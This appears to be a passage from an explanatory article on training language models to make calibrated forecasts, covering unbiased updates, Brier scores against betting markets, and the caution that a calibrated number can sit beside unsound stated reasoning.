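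Noise alone need not ruin calibration, however. Bereket and Leskovec's models also learned from single outcomes, and they became well calibrated once the division was removed. With an unbiased update, noise slows learning but does not shift the forecasts in a particular direction. Averaged targets also require many comparable cases, which are available for football but not for most elections or court rulings. Where they are unavailable, a developer has to use single outcomes and make sure that the algorithm's updates are unbiased.

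To keep the training from damaging the model's reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model forecast without reasoning or excluded the reasoning tokens from the update. Without reasoning, their 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. But the trained model had the same Brier score as both that leading model and a simple statistical table, so the training did not produce more accurate forecasts than a method that needs far less computation.

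When they kept the reasoning but excluded it from the update, it still supported the forecast that followed. This matters to anyone who reads the explanation as well as the number, because a forecast can be calibrated even if the argument for it is unsound. Bereket and Leskovec likewise warn that their gene model's probabilities matched the experiments but may not have come from careful reasoning about uncertainty.
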